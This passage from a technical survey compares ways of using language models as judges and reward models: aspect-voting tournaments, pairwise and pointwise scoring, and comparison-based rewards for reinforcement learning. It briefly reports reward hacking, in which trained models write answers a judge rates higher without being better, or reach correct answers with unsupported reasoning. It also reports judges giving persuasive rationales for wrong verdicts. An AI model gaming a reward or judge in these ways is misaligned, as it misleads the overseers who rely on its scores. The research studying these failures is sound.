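| GPT-5.2, HLE | 12.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, chess validity | 52.7 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
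| GPT-5.2, chess optimality | 1.87 | 1.52 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Gemini, AIME | 96.7 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini, HMMT | 50.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Gemini, HLE | 48.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini, chess validity | 99.0 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini, chess optimality | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Aspects contribute more in nine of the ten rows. Both gains are measured from the same final score, so the difference between them equals the difference between the scores for yes/no votes on aspects and for general comparison. In four of the nine rows, that difference is only one or two problems. The evidence is strongest for GPT-5.2 on the AIME, where the difference is 13 problems, and for Gemini on HLE, where it is nine.

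The two factors can work together, as they did for chess validity with GPT-5.2. A random pick was legal 57.3% of the time, and at least one of the eight candidates was legal on 80% of problems. By the recovery measure from the section on choosing one response out of four, general comparison captured 19% of the possible gain, yes/no votes captured 21%, and aspects with comparison captured 56%.

Some of the gain from comparison may come from avoiding ties, since five yes/no votes allow only six different totals for eight candidates. Guan and Du don't report how often candidates tied for first place. The yes/no method also made only 40 calls, while the tournament made 70. Nobody tried asking each yes/no question twice, which would have made the numbers of calls similar and allowed more distinct totals.

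The experiment did not include a general judge that reads one solution at a time, so it cannot show how much aspects would add to ordinary pointwise scoring. Subramanian's small decision model gives some reason to doubt that they would add much, since it did worse on two of three benchmarks with six general checks than with a single yes/no question.

### A smaller effect in other experiments

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured the benefit of judging one aspect at a time in a different setting, with one of the same judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge read a successful and a failed attempt by an AI agent at a task done by typing computer commands. It scored both attempts on three criteria, each in a separate call: whether the attempt met every requirement, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors.

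Each criterion alone identified the successful attempt in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs, and the three together in 78.3%. Averaging sixteen repeated evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Combining criteria and repeating evaluations therefore helped by similar amounts, and some of the benefit of using three criteria could come from calling the model three times.

Kwok and colleagues also combined the three criteria with eight repeats and a tournament in a full selection system. When the system chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task, success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing the best attempt would have reached 92.1%, so the system achieved 38% of the possible gain.

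Splitting up a judgment can also make it worse. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested judges on whether a reference text supports an answer. On one dataset, four judges were 7 to 16 points more accurate when they assessed the answer as a whole than when they broke it into parts. Most of the difference came from answers that the text partly supported. On another dataset, every judge was at least as accurate when it broke the answer into parts. A survey of such methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), also concludes that splitting up a judgment is not always better.

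### Why the general judge did so badly

Much of the apparent benefit of aspects in the tournament depends on the weakness of the general judge, which scored below majority voting in six of the ten rows. Elsewhere, comparison without separate aspect votes has done much better. GenSelect beat majority voting when it compared pairs. Singh and colleagues found that on the HMMT, a general pairwise judge chose correctly 10.0 points more often than a pointwise one with GPT-OSS-20B, and 6.7 points more often with a small Qwen model. Their result makes the general judge's low scores in the tournament surprising, though it doesn't contradict them, since their pointwise judge also used a general question.

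Asking the general judge five times did little to help. Compared with a single verdict per match, five verdicts added between 0.7 and 3.2 points on the tasks with definite answers. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, offer an explanation. Let $p$ be the probability that a judge ranks a particular wrong solution above a particular correct one. This error splits into two parts:

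$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the squared bias, which reflects consistent mistakes, and the second is the variance, which reflects mistakes that vary from one judgment to the next. Repeating the judgment makes the verdict more stable, but it can still be wrong. If the judge errs 20% of the time on a pair, a majority of five independent verdicts errs only 6% of the time, but if the judge errs 80% of the time, the majority errs 94% of the time. Buvanesh and colleagues studied two small models that judged their own solutions and estimated that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error that remains however often the judgment is repeated.

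Five aspect judges have an advantage over five copies of one judge if the aspect judges are wrong about different pairs, as in the geometry example. Guan and Du attribute most of the aspects' benefit to this diversity. But in the experiment by Lifshitz and colleagues, diversity added little over repeating the best single check, which used a specific question. "Which solution is better?" is vague, and a judge could reasonably answer it by choosing the clearer explanation. Perhaps the tournament gained more from having at least one good question than from having five. Running it with five votes on which solution contains fewer mistakes would test this.

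Differences in reasoning may also have contributed. Every aspect instruction tells the judge to think out loud. Guan and Du don't print the general judge's instructions, so that judge may not have been told to do the same. This would matter a great deal if the models did little reasoning by default, and the generators' scores suggest that something was limiting the models' performance. In Guan and Du's experiment, GPT-5.2 reached only 66.0% on the AIME, even with majority voting. On Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which covers the 2024 and 2025 problems, it averages 96.9% with a single attempt. On HMMT problems from February 2025 and two later rounds, it scored 26.9% with majority voting in the experiment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports 99.4% on the February 2025 round alone, with reasoning at its maximum.

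According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, the model does no extra reasoning unless the developer switches it on. Guan and Du don't state their setting, but if they used the default, that could explain most of GPT-5.2's shortfall. It is less clear why GPT-5-mini, an older model, also did badly. Majority voting over GPT-5-mini's own solutions scored 53.3% on the AIME, whereas Vals AI measured 91.5% for single attempts. A limit on answer length or strict rules for matching answers could have lowered both models' scores.

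Position bias may also play a part. GPT-5-mini's aspect judges strongly favoured the second solution shown when they compared GPT-5.2's solutions, choosing the first only 32% to 36% of the time. The tournament turns contradictory verdicts into random votes. If the general judge has the same bias, its five verdicts are likely to contradict themselves on the same pairs, and the match is then decided at random. Five aspect judges may not all contradict themselves on the same pair. Singh and colleagues lose less information here because they weight each win by its margin.

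### Steering the choice with an extra aspect

Because the judges vote separately, a user can change what the system selects without training a judge or generating new candidates. Guan and Du kept the original five judges, whose votes count once each, and added a sixth whose vote has an adjustable weight $w$. The new judge voted for the more concise solution on the mathematics problems and for attacking play in chess optimality.

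Suppose the new judge prefers the short solution and its vote has a weight of 3. If the five original judges favour the long solution by three votes to two, the short one wins by five votes to three. If they favour the long one by four to one, the result is a four-all tie, and if they favour it unanimously, it still wins. When all five abstain, the new judge decides the match alone. The extra aspect therefore has the most influence when the original vote is close, which should protect correct solutions from losing to much shorter wrong ones.

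The table shows the change when the weight goes from 0 to 3. A forcing move is a check or a capture.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of chosen solution, AIME | −13% | −16% |
| Average length of chosen solution, HMMT | −8% | −14% |
| Chess problems with a forcing move chosen | +36% | +42% |

The candidates limit how far steering can go, because the system cannot choose a solution shorter than the shortest candidate. A weight of 3 achieved 36% to 79% of the possible reduction in length. In chess, it achieved 57% to 61% of the possible increase in forcing moves.

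Accuracy fell by at most three problems on either mathematics test. Guan and Du call this drop small, and on the AIME it is at most two percentage points. On the HMMT, though, a drop of three problems is 3.2 points, which equals the tournament's lead over yes/no votes with GPT-5.2. Guan and Du do not report whether the preference for attacking moves led to worse chess.

A developer can also use the votes to see roughly why a solution won, but an aspect's name may not match what its judge actually responded to, as in the seating problem.

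### Cost and missing comparisons

Each call in the tournament contains two solutions, and each judge reads every pair twice. If the solutions are much longer than the problem, the judges read 3.5 times as much text as in yes/no voting with eight candidates, and close to four times as much with larger sets. The tournament is also slower, because all the yes/no votes can run at once, while a tournament of eight takes three successive rounds.

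The knockout loses some accuracy too. For GPT-5.2 on chess validity, Guan and Du instead compared all 28 pairs and chose the candidate with the most wins. This raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.7%, closing more than half of the remaining gap to a perfect choice, but required four times as many matches.

Kwok and colleagues use a schedule that needs fewer calls than comparing all pairs but still gives a candidate a second chance after a defeat. The system places the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second. It then compares each of the few that did best with every other candidate. With eight candidates and two leaders, this takes 21 calls per criterion. The knockout takes 14 when it shows each pair in both orders, and comparing all pairs in both orders takes 56.

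Guan and Du did not test list selection, in which one call would show the judge all eight solutions. They also did not try a pairwise judge with all five aspects in a single prompt, which would need a fifth of the calls and would show whether separate votes justify the extra calls. Scoring larger groups together could be a strong alternative. Buvanesh and colleagues had models score random groups of four solutions and repeated this with new groups. On the HMMT and a set of puzzles, the best accuracy with this method was 2 to 7 points higher than with either pointwise scoring or the pairwise method of Singh and colleagues. On programming problems, all three methods did about equally well, and groups of eight increased the bias.

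Four of the five tasks have answers that a program can check, and a judge can do well on them by finding errors, whatever aspect it is told to consider. Aspects ought to matter more for writing or summarising, where a response can be accurate but badly organised. Guan and Du expect their method to work well on such tasks, but their only evidence is the chess optimality test.

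## Reward models trained to see the candidates together

Most of the judges described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. A developer who trains a model to judge also has to choose how many responses it will read at a time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues combined two protocols in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, reads the prompt and all the candidates together. It first writes principles suited to the prompt, such as brevity and faithfulness to the source for a summary. It then writes a critique of every candidate and gives each candidate a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The researchers call the design pointwise because each response gets its own score. The judge still has the joint view, because it reads all the candidates before scoring them, and it also uses deliberation and aspects.

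Because the output is a set of scores, the system can run the judge several times and add them up:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score of candidate $i$ in run $j$, and $k$ is the number of runs. If one run gives two candidates 8 and 8, and a second run with different principles gives them 7 and 9, the totals are 15 and 17, which breaks the tie. The system also shuffles the candidates before each run.

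In the first of two training stages, the researchers sampled several judgments of each set of responses and kept those that gave the known best response the highest score. They dropped sets that the model always judged correctly, since these were too easy for it to learn from. For some judgments they told the model in advance which response was best, but it then sometimes wrote critiques without properly assessing the responses, especially on reasoning tasks.

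The second stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several outputs for the same input and training makes the above-average ones more likely. A judgment received a reward of +1 if it scored the best response above all the others, and −1 otherwise, including when the best response tied for first place.

### What the principles and the repeated runs add

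Liu and colleagues trained several other judges from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, using as much of the same data as each design allowed. In the table below, RMB is another benchmark of reward models, and all figures are percentages.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generative judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
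| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise scalar model | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 runs | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

When run once, DeepSeek-GRM leads the pairwise scalar model by 0.9 points on average, entirely because of its results on RMB. Both scalar models beat it by at least five points on questions with a correct answer, where a judge that has principles to follow still has to solve the problem.

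The reported gain from 32 runs is 3.1 points, measured against a single run with some randomness in the choice of words, which scored 67.9%. A single run that always took the most likely word scored 69.9%, the figure in the table, and 32 runs improved on that by only 1.1 points. Filtering the runs added another 1.8 points. The researchers trained a scalar model to recognise sound judgments, and the system summed only the 16 runs that this model rated highest. Eight runs with the same kind of filter reached 72.0%, which is higher than the score for 32 runs without a filter.

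The principles helped too. Without them, accuracy with one run fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. An earlier test with untrained judges suggests that the choice of principles matters more than having some. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with principles the researchers had kept because they led to correct verdicts. The weaker Gemma model scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same three conditions. A deployed system couldn't filter principles this way, since it would need to know the right verdicts already.

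Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing all three factors in one study, *RewardAnything*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to read a list of responses and a user-supplied principle, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, then reason in writing before scoring and ranking the whole list. They removed one feature at a time and measured how many pairs of responses the judge ordered correctly, on 1,002 lists with principles it had not seen in training.

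| Version of the judge | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.9% |
| No written reasoning when judging | 73.9% |
| Training on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| No principles | 67.4% |
| Training by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |
| Base model without this training | 71.3% |

The principle, the reasoning and seeing the candidates together all seem to matter, but the experiment's design exaggerates their value. The principle determines which ranking is right, so a judge without it has to guess what the user wants. A judge trained to score after reasoning is likely to do badly when it has to skip the reasoning. The benchmark also consists of lists, which may favour a judge trained on lists. The drop from 81.9% to 73.2% is therefore weak evidence that seeing the candidates together would help as much elsewhere. The training method mattered more than any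 of these three factors, since the judge trained by imitation did worse than the base model.

### Pairwise and pointwise judges trained on the same pairs

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges that differed less from each other. They trained pairwise and pointwise versions of two Llama models on the same 22,000 pairs of responses. About 17,000 pairs were based on real chatbot prompts, and the worse response in each pair answered a slightly altered version of the prompt. The other 5,000 each contained a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

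The pairwise judge reasons about both responses together and earns a reward for naming the better one. The pointwise judge reasons about one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It earns a reward for its two judgments if the better response gets the higher score. Like a scalar reward model, it learns from pairs without seeing the two responses together.

In the next table, a pairwise judge counts as right if it picks the better response in both orders, and as undecided if its choice changes with the order. A pointwise judge counts as undecided if it gives both responses the same score. The half-credit columns count each undecided case as half right.

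| Judge | PPE correctness: right | Undecided | Half credit | JudgeBench: right | Undecided | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise | 39.1% | 36.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% | 27.7% | 55.9% |
| 8B pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| 70B pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% | 60.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% |
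| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judges do better when the measure requires consistency. The small pointwise judge leads by about ten points on PPE even when the pairwise judge was specially trained against position bias. But with half credit, most of that lead disappears, and the two protocols are within about a point of each other on PPE at both sizes. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge leads by 3.3 points at the small size and trails by 2.0 points (seven of the 350 pairs) at the large one. So after the same training, neither protocol has a clear advantage for choosing between two responses.

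The special training rewarded the pairwise judge only if it chose the right response in both orders. On PPE, this made the judge more consistent but not much more accurate. Contradictory verdicts fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, while accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%.

J1 also gives some evidence on whether judges need to be told to plan their assessment. The standard pairwise prompt only told the judge to think, while another version told it to plan how it would assess the responses and then follow the plan. Small judges trained with the two prompts scored almost the same on RewardBench (85.8% with the plan and 85.7% without). The planning version was 2.3 points better on JudgeBench and 1.6 points worse on RM-Bench. Judges trained with the standard prompt learned to write out criteria anyway, and often wrote their own reference answer too.

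*IRPM* uses a similar idea with pairs labelled by people. The judge writes four evaluations of each response, each ending in a score. An evaluation of the better response earns +1 if its score is above the average for the worse response, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for the worse response. Suppose the better response gets 8, 7, 6 and 8, and the worse one gets 7, 5, 6 and 6. The averages are 7.25 and 6. The first, second and fourth evaluations of the better response earn +1, but the third earns −1 because its score only equals the worse response's average. All four evaluations of the worse response earn +1. When people had marked one response as much better, its score had to be more than a point higher.

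A simpler reward would be the Bradley–Terry probability, which rises with the gap between the two scores, but training with it collapsed. A one-point lead already ranks the responses correctly, but a four-point lead gets a higher reward, so the model kept pushing the scores apart. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, had the same problem with a judge of generated images. They point out that on a scale with fixed ends, this reward drives good responses towards the top and bad ones towards the bottom. That would be harmful in best-of-N, where several good candidates could all end up with the highest score. Their solution also stops rewarding a larger gap once the score has cleared a set margin.

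To compare the protocols, the *IRPM* researchers trained four 32-billion-parameter judges on the same 21,000 pairs. Three of them are relevant here:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairwise judge with written reasoning | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| *IRPM*, one score per response | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| *IRPM*, mean of eight scores | 84.8% | 77.7% | 81.3% |

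With one score per response, the pointwise judge came within 0.6 points of the pairwise one on average, though it was well behind on RM-Bench and ahead on JudgeBench. The eight-score version used eight times as much computation. The results were again close when the researchers gave both protocols the same number of runs.

Averaging eight scores raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4% and reduced ties from 8.2% to 0.47%. If the 77.2% counts ties as errors, choosing at random in the ties that averaging removed would have produced about 3.9 of those 4.2 points.

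Written reasoning helped the trained pointwise judge modestly. An 8-billion-parameter version trained to give only a score averaged 71.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 74.0% for the version that wrote a critique first.

### Scoring all the candidates without writing anything

A judge can also see the responses together and score them without deliberating first. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a scalar reward model that reads up to four responses in one pass, for prompts that include images or video. The system joins the prompt and the responses into one text, with a marker between responses. At the last word of each response, a small added network turns the model's internal state into a score. The model doesn't write any reasons for its scores.

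Training uses a cross-entropy loss over all $N$ scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the response that people ranked first. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to that response. If the best of four responses scores 2 and the others score 1, 1 and 0, the probability is 53% and the loss is 0.63. Raising the best score to 3 increases the probability to 76% and lowers the loss to 0.28. With two responses, the formula is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

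The loss ignores the order of the responses below first place. When the researchers tried a loss that rewards getting the whole ranking right, average accuracy fell from 64.8% to 63.8%, so learning only which response is best was apparently enough.

In this design, each response's score can depend only on the prompt, that response and the responses before it. This is because the underlying language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at any word can't draw on later words. The fourth response's score can reflect the other three, but the first response is in effect scored pointwise. The same response can therefore get a different score in a different position. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to discourage position bias, but whichever response comes first is still scored without information about the others. A judge that writes its verdict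 after the last response doesn't have this limitation, because it can draw on all of them.

To test the effect of seeing the candidates together, the researchers trained a joint scorer and a single scorer on the same 73,000 examples, using two base models with 4 billion parameters each. The single scorer read one response at a time and learned from pairs of responses.

| Benchmark | Choice | Molmo2: joint | Molmo2: single | Qwen3-VL: joint | Qwen3-VL: single |
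|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (images) | Two | 62.1% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench (images) | Two | 73.8% | 61.9% | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (images) | Two | 88.8% | 64.7% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| MR²Bench-Image | Four | 52.5% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 49.6% |
| VideoRewardBench | Two | 64.3% | 60.8% | 64.9% | 58.1% |
| MR²Bench-Video | Four | 47.1% | 37.6% | 47.5% | 40.6% |
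| Average | | 64.8% | 54.0% | 65.1% | 63.0% |

With Molmo2, the joint scorer scored higher on every test, by an average of 10.8 points. With Qwen3-VL, its average lead was only 2.1 points, and the single scorer did better on all three pairwise image benchmarks. The joint scorer did better on the pairwise video benchmark and both tests with four responses. The two Qwen3-VL scorers differed by 9.2 points on MR²Bench-Image, or about 22 of its 240 prompts, and by 6.9 points on MR²Bench-Video, or about 34 of its 495 prompts.

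The results on four responses are the most relevant to best-of-N, and they favour the joint scorer with both base models. They don't prove that seeing the other responses caused the improvement, because the loss changed too. The joint scorer could learn from whole lists in which people had marked the best response, while the single scorer learned from pairs. Training a single scorer with the cross-entropy loss over the same lists would separate the two explanations, and this is possible because the loss needs only a score for each response.

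The joint scorer based on Molmo2, trained on all 436,000 examples, averaged 71.2% on the six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5 used as a pairwise judge. But GPT-5 was far better at choosing among four responses to an image, scoring 87.1% to the joint scorer's 62.5%.

Yang and colleagues also tested judges that write their verdicts, having them choose the best of four responses either directly or through six pairwise comparisons. On the image test, choosing directly was better for only five of 13 judges, although GPT-5 did about equally well both ways (87.5% directly and 87.1% with pairs). R1-Reward, which normally compares pairs, fell from 58.8% to 40.0% on images and from 44.9% to 36.0% on video when it had to choose from the full list. A judge built for pairs may therefore not work as well on lists.

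The joint scorer is also faster, because it processes the image or video only once. With four responses to a video, it took about a quarter as long as four separate passes. With images, where the responses make up more of the text, it took about half as long.

### Comparisons as rewards for training

Reinforcement learning places different demands on a judge. Best-of-N needs only the winner, while GRPO needs a reward for every response that the model in training has written. It turns the rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each response:

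$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Only the differences between rewards within the group matter, so comparing the responses seems a natural way to produce the rewards.

The main objection to pairwise comparison is again the amount of computation it requires. *IRPM* compared its judge with one that matched each of eight responses against four others, for 32 comparisons per prompt. The *IRPM* judge needed only eight evaluations. It also took 210 seconds per training step, while another pairwise judge took 560. The *IRPM* judge took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours when used.

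Training with the judge that used less compute did not produce a worse model. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, and to 56.6% when *IRPM* scored each response four times. The second score was higher than either pairwise judge produced with similar compute. Those judges had different training data, however, so the protocol may not explain the difference.

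Yang and colleagues used their joint scorer in GRPO with four responses per prompt. On WildVision, which tests open-ended answers about images, the trained model's win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. With the single scorer, it rose only to 55.8%, the best result from several settings. But the single scorer based on Molmo2 had also been much less accurate in the benchmark comparison, so a more accurate one might have closed some of the gap.

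Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used comparison for a narrower purpose. When a program rewards a model only for correct final answers, the model can earn the full reward for a solution that doesn't support its answer. In one of their examples, the working leads to X = −11, but the final answer is 10, which happens to be correct. Their judge therefore reads all the correct solutions to a problem together and ranks them by the quality of the reasoning, with ties allowed. Each solution gets one point for every solution ranked below it and half a point for every tie, divided by the number of other correct solutions:

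$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{K - 1}$$

Here $b_i$ is the number of solutions below solution $i$, $c_i$ is the number tied with it, and $K$ is the number of correct solutions. If A comes first, B and C tie, and D comes last, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The system subtracts the average, 0.5, and adds the result to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The final rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong solutions get 0.

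To test how stable the rewards were, the researchers judged eight solutions to each of 500 problems four times. The average variance between repeats was 0.026 when the judge model scored solutions separately and 0.016 when the same model ranked them together, a fall of about 38%. They attribute the fall to the shared standard that a single comparison provides. Low variance doesn't prove that the rewards are accurate, however, and part of the fall may occur because the ranking method gives every wrong solution an adjustment of zero, so a solution that is always marked wrong adds no variance.

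The training results are better evidence. The researchers tested the trained models on 2,500 questions and counted an answer only if it was correct and the reasoning supported it. The model trained on correct answers alone scored 47.4%. Adding separate scores for the reasoning raised this to 52.3%, and joint ranking raised it to 54.7% with one judge call per problem instead of eight. Most of the gain came from judging the reasoning at all. A language model decided whether the reasoning supported the answer, but joint ranking also had higher ordinary accuracy, at 55.9% compared with 53.8% for separate scores.

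*RRC* addresses a problem with rewards based on a judge's probabilities. A common method compares each response with a reference response and uses the probability of a win as the reward. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, its verdict is nearly deterministic, so four responses might all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.999. The difference is meaningless, but dividing by the four rewards' tiny standard deviation gives the second response an advantage of −1.7, as if it were much worse than the rest.

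The proposed solution is instead to set each response's reward to the number of comparisons it wins. In one version, the judge compares the responses in a group with one another. In the other, it compares each response with a fixed set written by a reference model. The researchers present the fixed set as requiring less computation, but this depends on its size. With 16 responses and eight fixed ones, the judge makes 128 comparisons, more than the 120 needed to compare every pair in the group.

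Counting wins within a group can make small differences in quality look large. If the judge never declares a tie, four almost identical responses can get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, just like four responses of very different quality. Jia and colleagues avoid this by allowing ties. Comparing each response with a fixed set can also help, because similar responses should beat about the same number of its members.

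The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B with judges of the same size. In the version below, the model reasoned before answering. Three of the generative methods use the same trained judge, so they differ mainly in how they turn its comparisons into rewards. The others remove reasoning or add votes.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
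| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Win probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Win probability, judge without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against a fixed set | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against a fixed set, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

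Counting wins beat both probability methods on all five tests. Counting wins against a fixed set of opponents did slightly better than counting them within the group, possibly because the fixed opponents stay the same while the model in training changes. On MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, the scalar and probability rewards made the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning, while wins against a fixed set left its score unchanged until the researchers added votes.

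Language models also judge the answers in the first three tests, and a model trained against a reasoning judge can learn to write answers that the judge rates higher but that are no better. The 6.6-point lead over the win-probability reward on MATH-500 is harder to explain this way, because the problems in that test have definite answers.

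## Do the written reasons explain the choice?

Training rewarded most of the judges described so far for correct verdicts, regardless of the reasons they wrote. The written reasons still seem to make these judges more interpretable than a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. People use "interpretable" to mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

The claim that a judge's written reasons explain its choice may mean any of three things. It may mean that a reader can follow the reasons, which researchers can test by hiding the verdict and asking people to work it out from the reasons. It may mean that the judge gives the reasons a person would give, which researchers can test by comparing them with reasons people wrote for the same responses. Or it may mean that the reasons name what caused the verdict. Testing this requires an experiment that changes the property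 the judge cites and records whether the verdict changes too.

### Clear reasons for wrong verdicts

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran the hidden-verdict test on 390 rationales by language models and 75 by people, in English, Norwegian and Urdu. The readers, who saw neither the prompt nor the responses, recovered the writer's choice from 99% of the human rationales. When a judge had disagreed with the human verdict, they recovered the judge's choice from 87% of its rationales and the human choice from 2%. The wrong verdicts therefore usually came with clear arguments, and the rationale alone would not warn a reader that the verdict was wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also warns that judges' outputs often look coherent when they are wrong.

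The written reasons come from a benchmark with 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator compared the responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each verdict. Annotators could call a tie. Twelve language models then judged the same pairs on the same criteria.

Annotators declared a tie in 94.6% of the safety verdicts and 72.4% of the truthfulness verdicts, so a judge that always chose a tie would look accurate on both. The researchers therefore use macro-F1. For each possible verdict (A, B or tie), the F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the three scores, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. The table shows the six judges that did best on overall quality.

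| Judge | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 40.2 | 53.2 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9 | 38.3 | 50.1 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0 | 34.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1 | 36.7 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 47.7 |
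| Always the most common verdict | 23.0 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 22.9 |

Among the twelve judges, those that did badly overall also tended to do badly on the separate criteria, but a good overall score did not guarantee good scores by criterion. GPT-4o-mini was within three points of the leader on overall quality, yet on truthfulness and safety it did worse than always guessing the same answer would. This is probably because the judges declared far fewer ties than the annotators did. On safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini was right only 6% of the time because it almost always named one response as safer, even when the annotator saw no difference.

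Judging each criterion in a separate call lowered average macro-F1 by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts and by 3.0 points when they also wrote reasons. Voting separately on aspects had improved Guan and Du's tournament, but that tournament used the votes only to find the best solution, and most of its tasks had checkable answers. Here each verdict had to match a person's opinion on that criterion.

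Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the benchmark can't measure how often two people would agree. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had three people rate each of 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. When rating how acceptable the language was, five model judges correlated with one another at 0.36, as did the people, but the correlation between judges and people was only 0.21. As in Anand's SummEval test, judges that agreed with one another did not necessarily agree with people. Judges and people correlated at 0.42 on whether an answer met the requirements of the task, which is easier to verify. This was close to the 0.47 between people.

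### Right verdicts for other reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured directly whether judges give the reasons that people give. They started from HelpSteer3, a collection of pairs on which experts explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another model matches the judge's reasons to the expert's, using each reason at most once so that one vague remark cannot count several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is

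$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $H_k$ is the number of expert reasons for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the total credit for matches, with up to one point per reason. A judge that recovers two of four reasons for one pair and one of five for another scores (0.5 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.35.

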